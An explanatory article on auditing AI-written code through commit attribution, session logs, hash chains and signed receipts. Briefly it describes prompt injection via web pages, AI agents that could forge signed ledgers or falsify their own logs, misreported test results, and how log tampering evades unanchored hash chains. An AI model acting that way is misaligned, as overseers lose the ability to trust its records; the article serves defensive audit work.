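# Auditing AI-written software with build receipts, bills of materials and sandboxes

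## What must an auditor know about software an AI assistant changed?

A coding assistant consists of a language model and a harness, the program that passes the model instructions and carries out its tool calls. Through these calls, the assistant can read and edit files, run commands, install packages and prepare a release. Auditing software that an assistant has changed means using records to work out how the software reached its current state. The auditor may be a customer's security reviewer, a colleague deciding whether to ship, or someone investigating a break-in. The auditor did not watch the work, and often the developer who asked for it did not either.

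At the companies that publish figures, AI assistants now write most of the new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). That figure counts code that engineers then approved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80% as of May 2026, counting lines merged to production that the company can attribute to its model Claude. Its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic adds that its attribution pipeline has gaps, so even a company that makes the model and owns the repository cannot tell whether the model wrote every line. Nobody has measured the share across the whole industry. The closest figure in EconoTimes' *Google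 Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) comes from a survey by the code-checking company Sonar. Respondents estimated an average of 42% for 2025, but this covers code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", a broader category than code that AI wrote.

### A small invented change

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to let users of a small web service upload spreadsheet data as CSV (comma-separated values), a plain-text format for tables. The assistant edits three files, installs one package, which brings in four more, and copies a 60-line parser from a library into the project. It then runs the tests, makes one more edit, and reports that all tests pass.

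Nothing here is sinister, and thousands of changes like it go through every day. Six months later an auditor wants to know what happened.

### From request to deployment

A request starts the assistant. It can be a sentence a developer types, a ticket in a task tracker, or an instruction from another program. The harness then opens a session, which is one run of the assistant, and sends the model the request, standing instructions and some of the project's files. The model replies with text or with a tool call, such as a command to run the tests. The harness carries out the call and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a closing report. One session can start others, and several may work on the same change.

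The session's changes enter the project's permanent record only with a commit, one recorded change in the version history that stores the new state of the files with an author's name, a date and a message. The commit keeps little besides the session's outcome, so it will not show a package the assistant tried and then removed, or a web page it read. In many teams the developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the main branch, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back.

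A build turns the source into something that runs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that grades how trustworthy build and source records are, defines a build as a process that transforms input artifacts into output artifacts. SLSA uses "artifact" for any fixed blob of data, including a commit. It is more useful for an auditor to reserve the word for the file that somebody ships, such as a package, a program or a container image (a program bundled with what it needs to run). The producer usually publishes the artifact through a registry, which is a public or private store of packages. Finally, an operator deploys the artifact by installing it on the machines that serve users.

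Each handoff in this path had failed in practice long before assistants wrote much code. SLSA's list of cases includes The Great Suspender, where an attacker published software that did not come from its purported source. At SolarWinds, an attacker compromised the build platform and injected malicious behaviour during each build. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users downloaded it. Reading every line of the source would not have revealed the problem in these three cases, because it arose later. At SushiSwap, by contrast, a contractor with repository access pushed a malicious commit, which a second reviewer might have caught.

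SLSA's model of the supply chain also starts too late to cover an AI assistant's working session. It defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons" and treats it as the beginning of the chain. That is sensible for a human author, who mostly thinks and types before the commit, but an assistant also installs packages and runs commands. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which grades the evidence of how a revision was made, but it lets the repository's owner decide what process to expect, including whether anyone must keep a record of the session.

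### What a hash and a signature establish

Most of these records rely on two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a hash method secure when nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given fingerprint, or find two different files that share one. Any change to the file, even a single comma, will almost certainly produce a different fingerprint. An auditor who has the hash of the file a reviewer approved can therefore quickly check whether another file is the same, byte for byte.

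An auditor cannot tell from a hash who made the file. An auditor also cannot use the hash to detect tampering if an intruder can replace both the file and the published hash, since the two will still match.

A digital signature deals with that problem. The signer has two matching keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to give out. To sign a file, the signer's computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature with the public key. The check fails if the file has changed or if a different key made the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, which is what an auditor needs. The standard also says that all this depends on keeping the private key secret.

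A signature shows only that the signer had control of a key. It identifies a particular person or build system only if nobody else can use that key. An AI assistant may be able to use it, because assistants run commands on machines where keys are often left accessible. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool that keeps a signed ledger of what AI agents claim about code, and they acknowledge that an agent able to read the signing key could forge the ledger. Their remedy is to give the key to the process that executes the agent's tool calls, and never to the agent.

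Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that an authorised signer produced a record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the record's claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. If the closing report on the CSV import goes into a signed file, the signature will be valid whether or not the tests passed. The signature on a log that omits a command will also be valid. Nor can a signature stop somebody from deleting the whole record, which would leave the auditor with a gap in the records but no failed check.

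### The auditor's questions

Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells storage for software packages, so they have a commercial interest in people keeping more records. Their list of questions about a commit is still a good starting point. It covers which harness, model, tools and context affected the change, whether the agent kept to its task and to company policy, who owns the result, and whether a human reviewed it. An auditor who also cares about what happened after the commit has roughly seven questions to ask.

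An auditor may find it hard to tell who asked for a change. In one set-up that Kainan and Hershman describe, an agent on a remote machine takes a ticket from the tracker by itself and nobody watches the session. Their proposed record therefore requires the name of an accountable owner, while reviewers' names are optional. It can also be unclear which model acted, and the record has separate fields for the model that the user requested and the model that actually ran. This detail matters when a tool or model later turns out to be compromised, because somebody will then have to find every change it was involved in.

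An auditor can easily find out what changed, because version histories record it. It is much harder to find out what entered from outside. Packages are the most obvious outside material, but copied code and plain text count too. An attacker may plant instructions in a web page or bug report that the assistant reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. These instructions can alter the result without leaving any trace in the changed lines.

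An auditor needs to know when the tests ran as well as whether they passed. The last edit to the CSV import came after the test run, so "all tests pass" described an out-of-date version of the code. Tiwari and colleagues' tool ties every such claim to a hash of the code it covers and of everything that code depends on, and cancels the claim when any of it changes. In scripted experiments on five public projects, tying each claim only to the part of the code it named missed between 23% and 68% of the cases in which a change should have cancelled a claim. The tool also ignores what the agent said about the tests and records what it observed itself: the command, the exit code (a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed) and a hash of the output.

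Approval used to imply that a second person had read the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing them. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. However, Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck in its own work, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes there before they merge. An auditor therefore has to find out whether "approved" means that a colleague studied every line, that a colleague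 approved the change without reading it, or that a second model found no problems.

The remaining question, whether the shipped file came from the reviewed source, is the one on which The Great Suspender's users came to grief.

| Question | Record that might answer it |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | Session log: the ordered record of prompts, replies, tool calls and results |
| Which model and tools acted? | Session log; a trailer, meaning a labelled line such as "Assisted-by" at the end of a commit message |
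| What changed? | Version history |
| What entered from outside? | Software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components; the observations of a sandbox, an environment that limits what the assistant can reach |
| What did anyone test, and on which version? | Session log; a fresh test run on the committed code |
| Who approved it? | Review history of the pull request |
| Did the shipped file come from the reviewed source? | Build receipt: a signed statement of which build system made which artifact from which source |

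All seven questions are about how the software was produced. An auditor could answer all of them and still not know whether the new import function handles a malformed file safely. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from its scope.

### Why nobody can question an ended session

Software teams designed their controls on the assumption that the person who made a change could explain it later. The commit carries the author's name, so a reviewer can ask why the code needs a new package, and an auditor can ask again a year later. Kainan and Hershman write that an AI assistant leaves "no colleague to ask" once the session is over.

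During a session, the model's only information about the task is its context, the text that the harness feeds it. The session does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so nothing of the session remains in the model once the harness discards the context. If an auditor opens a new session with the same model, shows it the CSV import and asks why it chose that package, it will give a fluent answer, but the answer is a guess from reading the code. Loading the old transcript helps only a little, because the model is then reading the same record that the auditor could read. Some harnesses save notes from one session to the next, but those are also records, open to the same doubt as any others.

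This contrast is easy to exaggerate. People forget, change jobs and revise their reasons in hindsight, and the developer who made the request can still say what they asked for. A harness can also record every command in a session and its output, which is far more than any programmer records of an afternoon's work. Kainan and Hershman point out that harnesses already save such transcripts but don't link them to the commits they led to. Somebody has to set up both the saving and the link in advance, which for the CSV import means before the developer typed the request.

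## Can the version history show which changes an AI made?

Most software projects keep their version history in Git, which stores each commit with an author, a committer and a message. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever added it to the history. They are usually the same person, but they differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that somebody else sent in. Git takes the names and email addresses from settings on the machine where it runs and does not check them, so a developer, or any program that can run Git, can enter a colleague's name.

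*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) studied the marks that AI coding assistants leave on their work on GitHub, a site that hosts Git projects. Usually the developer is listed as the author and the assistant adds a trailer such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" at the end of the commit message. Some assistants list themselves as the author instead, and some add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Users can turn off all of these marks in a settings file.

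Git treats a trailer as ordinary text. The assistant, the harness, the code editor, a script or the developer can write one, and Git never checks whether the named co-author contributed to the change. Anyone preparing the commit can also delete the trailer. Changing it afterwards is harder to hide because the commit's hash covers the message as well as the files, so the altered commit gets a new hash.

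Some developers also sign their commits. The signature covers the trailer, but the trailer may already have been false when it was signed. If Git signs commits automatically on the developer's machine, even a commit that an assistant made there on its own will carry the developer's signature.

### Tracing individual lines

A trailer applies to a whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format for recording who or what wrote each line. One record has the following fields.

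| Field | What it holds | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Version, ID, timestamp | The version of the format, a unique identifier for the record, the time of recording | Yes |
| Version control | The system (such as Git) and the revision, which in Git is a commit hash | No |
| Tool | Name and version of the program that made the record | No |
| File | The path of each file with attributed lines | Yes |
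| Conversation link | A web address for the conversation that produced the lines, with optional links to the session or prompt | No |
| Contributor | "Human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown", with an optional model name | No |
| Line range | First and last line, with an optional hash of the text between them | Yes, except the hash |
| Metadata | Anything else, such as a confidence score | No |

For the CSV import, a record could attribute lines 42 to 101 of one file to a particular model and link to the conversation. Suppose the assistant copied those 60 lines, the parser, from a library. The format has no contributor type for copied code, so the record would probably list the lines as "ai", and an auditor would not learn about the library.

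Few of the fields are required. Cursor's shortest example of a valid record omits both the model and the revision. Without a revision, the line numbers are of little use, because they refer to one version of the file. The draft is also inconsistent, since its schema accepts only two-part version numbers such as "1.0" but its examples use "0.1.0".

To find out who wrote a line, an auditor first runs Git's blame command, which returns the last commit that changed the line. The auditor then looks up the trace record for that commit and finds the range that contains the line. Routine edits can easily make this procedure point to the wrong author. If a colleague renames one variable in the copied parser, blame returns the colleague's commit for every line that uses the variable, even though only a word in each has changed. An automatic formatter that re-indents the file can replace the blame result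 for all 60 lines at once.

Many teams also squash a pull request, combining its commits into a single new one. Blame then returns the new commit, while the trace record still holds the hash of an old one. Rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project, causes the same mismatch because each replayed commit gets a new hash. Jujutsu, an alternative to Git, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase. Cursor uses that identifier where it can, but for Git the trace format relies on the hash.

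The optional hash of the attributed text helps a tool find lines that have moved, but a single changed character inside the range prevents a match. The example in the draft also uses MurmurHash, which was designed for speed and not for resisting forgery, so a match is useful for searching but weak as evidence. Cursor says only that it expects different implementations for rebases and merges and is open to feedback. It also lets each team decide where to store the records, and the format has no field for a signature, so an auditor will need to ask where the team kept the records and who could edit them.

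In March 2026 GitHub introduced a simpler link from commits to session logs for its Copilot coding agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that Copilot is the author of each commit and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. Each commit message now also has an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer, which links to the full session log. An auditor can therefore trace a line of code to the session that produced it, though the log may not be reliable evidence. But the link is a line of text in the commit message, and it covers only this agent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that squash merges erase such metadata.

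### VS Code credits Copilot for other people's work

In spring 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, named Copilot as co-author of commits that developers had made without it. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!* traces the problem to a setting that Microsoft introduced in March with version 1.110. The setting was off by default. When switched on, it added the trailer "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits that involved AI-generated code. In April a Microsoft product manager proposed changing the default to "all", which added the trailer after any use of AI, even the completion of a line the developer was typing. A member of the VS Code team approved the change on 16 April, and Microsoft did not mention it in the release notes.

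Developers soon found the trailer on commits they had written entirely by themselves, and some had turned off the editor's AI features. VS Code added the line after the developer finished the message, so it never appeared in the message window. One developer threw away Copilot's suggested message, wrote a new one and still found Copilot in the log. heise's *WTF* reports that others deleted the line by hand, but it returned once they published the commit. When heise tried version 1.118, the default was "chatAndAgent", which is meant to add the trailer only when the developer has used the chatbot or the agent.

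The team member who approved the change apologised on the forum Hacker News for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. He also said some customers expect the editor to label AI-generated code. Microsoft then set the default back to "off" and corrected the faulty detection, for release in version 1.119.

False trailers added before the fix remain in the commits unless somebody rewrites the project's history, which few projects would do for this. With the setting off again, a commit without the trailer may still contain any amount of Copilot's work. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts three consecutive releases in which the default changed. Two developers who worked the same way that spring could have left different histories just because one updated the editor sooner.

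### The Linux kernel's disputed tag

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, started with a much more detailed label. At their 2025 Maintainers Summit, Sasha Levin pushed for a written policy on AI tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the discussion produced three principles: a human must take responsibility for every patch, purely machine-generated patches are unwelcome, and contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write up these principles but did not commit to enforcing them.

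The resulting document, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, came out with Linux 7.0. It asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, for example "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". It also forbids AI assistants from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, because only a human can legally certify this.

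On 1 July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" (*coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, 2026). He complained that the project's history had started to work like free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the details were for. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group did not bother with it.

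The next day Jeff Layton proposed that in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Layton, 2026). He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that the tag advertised proprietary products, and that it was unclear why the project collected the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the kernel, disagreed on every point. He said the project should get people to follow the rule. If he suspected that somebody had left the tag out, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". He did not mind if contributors made up a product name. He wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly.

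Layton answered "But why?" and asked what Greg Kroah-Hartman would do with the signal, because the right format depended on whether he would review the patch more carefully, ignore it or collect statistics. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied the next day that he did not care about statistics or the tag's wording. He needed to know when a patch required a different kind of evaluation from one that a person had written alone.

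Kroah-Hartman's argument is convincing for a patch under review, when the contributor can still answer questions. It is much less useful to someone reading the history years later. Layton's first objection matters more then, because if only some contributors disclose AI use, a patch without the tag could have been written by a person or an AI.

The shorter label won. On 22 July the documentation maintainer, Jonathan Corbet, reposted Brauner's change and asked whether there was really a consensus behind it. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. The same day, Layton pointed out that the kernel's patch-checking script rejected the new format. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested recording how the model had helped, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

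In the Linux 7.0 version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, the format for the "Assisted-by" tag includes the names of the AI tool and the model. In the current development version, the format is just "Assisted-by: LLM", optionally followed by analysis tools. Reviewers can still see that AI helped with a patch, but an auditor can no longer use the tags to find every patch that a compromised model worked on.

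### How much AI work has no label

To measure how much attribution is missing, researchers need to know how much of the work AI did, and they almost never do. One exception is a project that produced a computer-checked mathematical proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) states that sessions with language models generated all of the project's formal code and every one of its 2,778 commits. Only 788 of the commits (28.4%) are marked as AI work. Of these, 464 come from accounts named after an agent, and 324 come from human accounts with an agent as co-author. The other 1,990 look like human work in the history. This happened unintentionally, because early in the project the assistants ran in developers' terminals and used whatever Git credentials they found there. The team set up separate identities only later.

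For other projects, researchers have to compare different kinds of trace. Many assistants read configuration or instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, that developers store with the code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for these files and for marks in commits. Of 21,078 projects with configuration files for Claude, 63.6% also had commits that showed Claude's involvement. In a December 2024 snapshot, 28,909 projects had a configuration file for Cursor, but the researchers found no commits with Cursor's mark. A configuration file doesn't prove that anyone used the assistant, so some of these projects may have had nothing to disclose.

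In *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from a smaller and more selective sample. They scanned the full commit history of 4,738 projects set up for AI tools and found AI co-authors in 3,392 and none in the other 1,346. Some projects also have marked commits but no assistants' files. Robbes and colleagues found assistants' files in 12.08% of 128,018 GitHub projects, and marked commits in 11.51% of the projects without those files.

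The result also depends on where a researcher looks. When Khosravani and Mockus searched for Claude Code only by its account's email address, they found 28,154 commits. Searching commit messages as well brought the total to 850,157. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) added clues from pull requests to those from messages and accounts, and found 24% more commits. Some AI-assisted work leaves no marks that these methods can find. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) covers 23,065 student commits in 203 repositories from three years of a university prototyping course. None of the commits listed an AI as co-author, and where students acknowledged using AI, they did so in ordinary prose.

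Disclosure is also rare in scientific software. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, looked for attribution lines in 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific projects written in Python, from January to September 2026. The median share of commits with such a line was 0.57% in the quantum projects and 1.54% in the others. For pull requests, the medians were 0.43% and 4.56%. All eight of the other projects have a pull request form with a question about AI, compared with three of the eleven quantum projects, which may explain part of the gap. The figures also depend on a few conscientious contributors, one of whom made 97% of the disclosed commits in one project. These rates are far below the 75% or 80% that Google and Anthropic report for their own code. Scientists may use AI less or disclose it less, but the version history doesn't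 show which.

Some projects do not want the labels. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of the AI policies of popular open-source projects, found that 137 policies (48.8%) require disclosure and 131 give no guidance on it. Under the policy of Requests, a widely used Python library, contributors must remove any AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". The aim is reasonable, since a person who takes responsibility for code should not be able to blame a tool for it, but removing the tags also removes information that an auditor would want.

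Projects now give similar orders directly to the assistants. In October 2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined all 22,854 GitHub projects in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and recent activity. About a quarter had a file of standing instructions for assistants, which Zarzycki used language models to sort by topic. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid AI attribution and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it. The two sets of rules come mostly from different projects. The exact percentages are uncertain, because Zarzycki checked only 60 statements by hand and often disagreed with the models about their topic. The study also did not measure whether assistants obey the rules. Still, two projects that use AI equally can end up with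 very different histories if one of them bans the trailer.

### Recognising AI work without a label

If the label is missing, an auditor might try to recognise an assistant's work from the code. Several programs are designed to do this, and Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three of them along with eight general-purpose language models. For each of 18 programming problems, the test used one human solution and one from each of seven AI tools, giving 126 AI-generated programs in total. Two of the dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, called almost everything AI-generated and recognised practically none of the human code. Both still scored 50% for accuracy, because Djire compared the human programs with one AI tool at a time, so half of the programs in each comparison were AI-generated. Random guessing would score about the same, but it would also recognise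 about half of the human code.

Both detectors had an F1 score of 0 for recognising human code. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a detector's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). The language model GPT-5-mini did much better, scoring between 0.75 and 0.95 depending on which tool had written the AI code. However, its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when Djire told it to consider the code's vocabulary and purpose first.

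These results come from a very small and dated sample. With 36 programs in each comparison, one different answer changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points. The AI-generated programs come from a dataset published in February 2024, and from tools such as Code Llama and early versions of ChatGPT. Both failed detectors also date from 2024, so the test shows that they perform badly on unfamiliar samples, but it provides little evidence for the suggestion in Djire's title that detectors stop working as AI models improve. The programs are also short answers to exercises, unlike real commits, in which an assistant may change six lines of a file that several people wrote.

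*From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports that a newer detector's false alarm rate in its worst programming language is ten times its overall rate. False alarms are also much more common for single lines and blocks of code than for whole files, which makes the detector less reliable for auditors, who usually need to know about particular lines.

Researchers report far better results when they try to tell AI assistants apart. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five assistants and reached an F1 score of 97.2%. But the classifier had an easier job than an auditor does, because every pull request came from one of the five assistants and none came from a person working alone. Almost two-thirds came from OpenAI's Codex, so naming Codex every time would have been right that often. The classifier identified only 57% of the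 pull requests from Claude Code, which had the fewest examples. The most useful clue was whether commit messages ran over several lines, which can distinguish one product from another without showing whether a person used AI at all.

Ghaleb then added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. *AgenTag* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.89 for separating AI from human work when the sample contained equal numbers of each. Almost all of the useful evidence came from the pull request descriptions and commit messages rather than the code. Ghaleb also found that at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests mentioned an AI assistant, so some of the labels the detector learned from were wrong.

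Horikawa and colleagues tested detection in conditions closer to an auditor's. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the assistants' signatures and tested their detectors on projects left out of training. Given a random AI commit and a random human commit, the best detector rated the AI commit as more likely to be AI-made about 86% of the time. It found about half of the commits from recognised assistants. But those made up only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so only a third of the commits it flagged were really theirs.

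In a history of 100,000 commits, those rates would mean about 5,900 commits by assistants. The detector would flag roughly 8,800 commits, 2,900 of them correctly and 5,900 of them falsely. If assistants had made half of the commits, almost nine out of ten flags would be correct at the same error rates. A high score on an evenly mixed sample is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on a real project. The number of false alarms is also uncertain, because Horikawa and colleagues had to count every commit without a recognised mark as human, and some of those surely involved AI.

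The detectors mostly responded to the length of the message. In a typical project, the median commit message from Claude Code had 73 words, and the median human message had 10. Among commits of similar size, one detector scored Claude Code's commits higher than human ones only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer could probably defeat such a detector by asking the assistant to keep its messages short.

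Detectors also struggle to recognize commits from assistants they weren't trained on. When trained on the other four assistants, the same type of detector caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at its chosen threshold. This type of detector also became much worse at spotting Copilot's commits within ten months, then partly recovered, apparently because Copilot's standard message formats became less common and later returned.

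Horikawa and colleagues suggest using detectors only to decide which commits to review first. They say projects that need to know about AI use should require contributors to declare it, and should check automatically that the declaration is there. They also want the makers of assistants to record attribution at commit time, in signed data that survives squashing. The automatic check would still accept a false declaration that no AI was used.

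## What does a session log record, and can it be trusted?

The harness can save every message and tool call in a session log, including failed attempts that the commit leaves out. This log may exist even if the commit has no AI label.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for these logs, with five types of entry. Messages are the user's prompts and the model's replies. A tool call contains the tool's name and the model's instructions to it, and a tool result contains what the tool returned. Reasoning entries hold the text that some models write before they act. System events cover the rest, such as the start of the session or a change in the assistant's permissions. The format also has fields for the time, the model, the working folder and the state of the version history.

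### Hooks, proxies and summaries

Many harnesses let developers add hooks, small programs that run at set moments, such as before and after each tool call. A hook can record the exact command, its output and its exit code. A hook's main weakness is that the harness often runs on the developer's own machine, where the assistant's commands may have the same permissions as the harness. If they do, a command could edit the log file or switch off the hook. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format has a separate field for the name of the recording tool.

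A proxy is a separate program that forwards traffic and keeps a copy. It can sit between the harness and the model, where it records prompts, replies and any results the harness sends back. It can also sit between the harness and the tools. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting assistants to tools. A proxy can keep its records and signing key away from the assistant, but it misses any tool the harness runs directly.

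The assistant's own summary is the easiest record to read but the weakest evidence, because the model writes it from the text in its context and nothing ensures that it matches what happened.

| Point of capture | What it can record | What it can miss | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness hook | Commands, results, exit codes, refused requests | What a program does once a tool call has started it | Anyone who can change the harness's settings or files, possibly including the assistant |
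| Proxy | All traffic that passes through it | Tools that the harness runs directly | Whoever runs the proxy |
| Assistant's summary | The model's account of its work | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong | The model, or anyone who edits the text |

One tool call can start a script that performs hundreds of operations. When the assistant installs the package for the CSV import, a hook records the install command and the printed output, but not every file that the package's install script touches. Only operating-system-level monitoring would show all of them.

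Existing logs also differ in what they contain. In February 2026, *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), an early working copy of the same format, compared logs from 1,452 sessions of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor. All five tools' logs included messages and the details of each tool call. Four included the output of those calls, and only three gave the result a status, such as success or error. Cursor's logs had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names. The makers may have changed their formats since then.

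The software that converts logs to the common format fills some of these gaps itself. For Cursor, it invents a session identifier and records the model as "unknown". A signature on the converted record covers the invented identifier as well as the genuine fields, so an auditor should also ask for the original log.

### Requests, results and claims

A tool call in a log shows only that the model proposed an action. The harness may have refused the request, or the user may have declined it. An edit can also fail because the text it was supposed to replace is no longer in the file. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore uses separate fields for the proposed action, the command that ran, its effect, any policy check and any human approval.

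A harness may report a tool call as successful because the test command ran, even if half of the tests failed. An auditor needs the exit code or the test output to know whether the tests passed.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log, then searched it for the policy check on the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the dedicated field returned just that one. They chose both the failure and the search terms, so the test illustrates the benefit but doesn't measure it in real investigations.

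The assistant's claims about its work, such as "All tests pass", should be treated separately from the evidence for them. The test program's output is independent evidence for that claim only if the harness captured the output directly and the tests ran on the code in question.

### A hash chain on four events

Anyone who can open an ordinary log file can rewrite it. A hash chain makes some changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next:

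h(i) = H(h(i−1) || event i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the two bars join two pieces of data, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on all the events up to that point. The table applies this to the CSV import, using invented four-character hashes.

| i | Event | Stored h(i) | h(i) recalculated after a change to event 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits three files and copies in a parser | 7a1c | 7a1c |
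| 2 | Installs package A | e03f | 5b92 |
| 3 | Runs the tests, which pass | 91d6 | c84a |
| 4 | Edits the import function again | 2fb8 | 06e7 |

Suppose package A turns out to be malicious, and a forger changes event 2 to "Installs package B". An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 5b92 for event 2 instead of e03f, and knows that something is wrong. If the forger replaces the stored e03f with 5b92, the mismatch moves to event 3, because its hash, 91d6, was calculated from e03f. To hide the change, the forger has to replace every later hash too.

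But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain, because the hash method is public and needs no secret key. A short program can do this in a moment, and the new version will pass every check. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) therefore requires anchoring, which means regularly storing the latest hash somewhere that the program writing the log cannot change. This could be a trusted timestamp service, write-once storage or a public log. If a colleague received the hash 2fb8 when the session ended, they could detect the forgery because the forged chain ends in 06e7 instead.

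Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Without event 4 and its hash, the first three events still form a valid chain that ends in 91d6. Somebody might well want to delete event 4, because the log would then show the tests running after the last edit. An auditor who had saved 91d6 would not notice the deletion without a later hash or other outside evidence of event 4.

An event that the harness never captured is harder to detect. If the assistant ran another command between events 2 and 3 through a tool without a hook, event 3 would still follow directly from event 2 in the chain. No hash would be missing, so anchoring the chain would not reveal the omission.

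Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these weaknesses on an artificial log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an event at each of ten positions, and the plain chain exposed the change at nine of them, missing only the last event in the log, which has no event after it. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on the number of positions tested, and the main finding is that the end of the log is unprotected. Sealing each batch of 100 events under a combined hash closed this gap, but this works only if the forger cannot also replace the combined hash.

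The plain chain also failed to detect any forks. In a fork, somebody keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. Each version is valid by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected all of the forks by comparing them with hashes anchored on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. At one event per second, roughly the last 100 seconds of the log could still be changed without detection. If an intruder takes over the machine, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards, however often the log is anchored.

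Most software teams would not need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough for internal audits, and recommend public anchoring for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. In *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, Santos (2026) built a blockchain record of AI code changes but recommends existing timestamp services to anyone who only needs to prove when a record existed. Santos adds that an operator can invent a record before anchoring it, and the anchor would then prove only that the invented record existed on that date.

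### Signed receipts and signed conversations

A signature makes forgery harder because the forger needs the private key. Farley proposes signing a small receipt for every tool call. For the package installation, the receipt would contain the tool's name, the time, the signer's identity and the decision, which can be "allow", "deny", "rate_limit" or "require_approval". It can also contain a hash of the policy behind the decision, a note on whether a sandbox was active, and the hash of the previous receipt.

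This receipt records a decision about a request. "Allow" means the policy permitted the installation, which may still have failed. If an action runs after waiting for human approval, a later receipt records the outcome.

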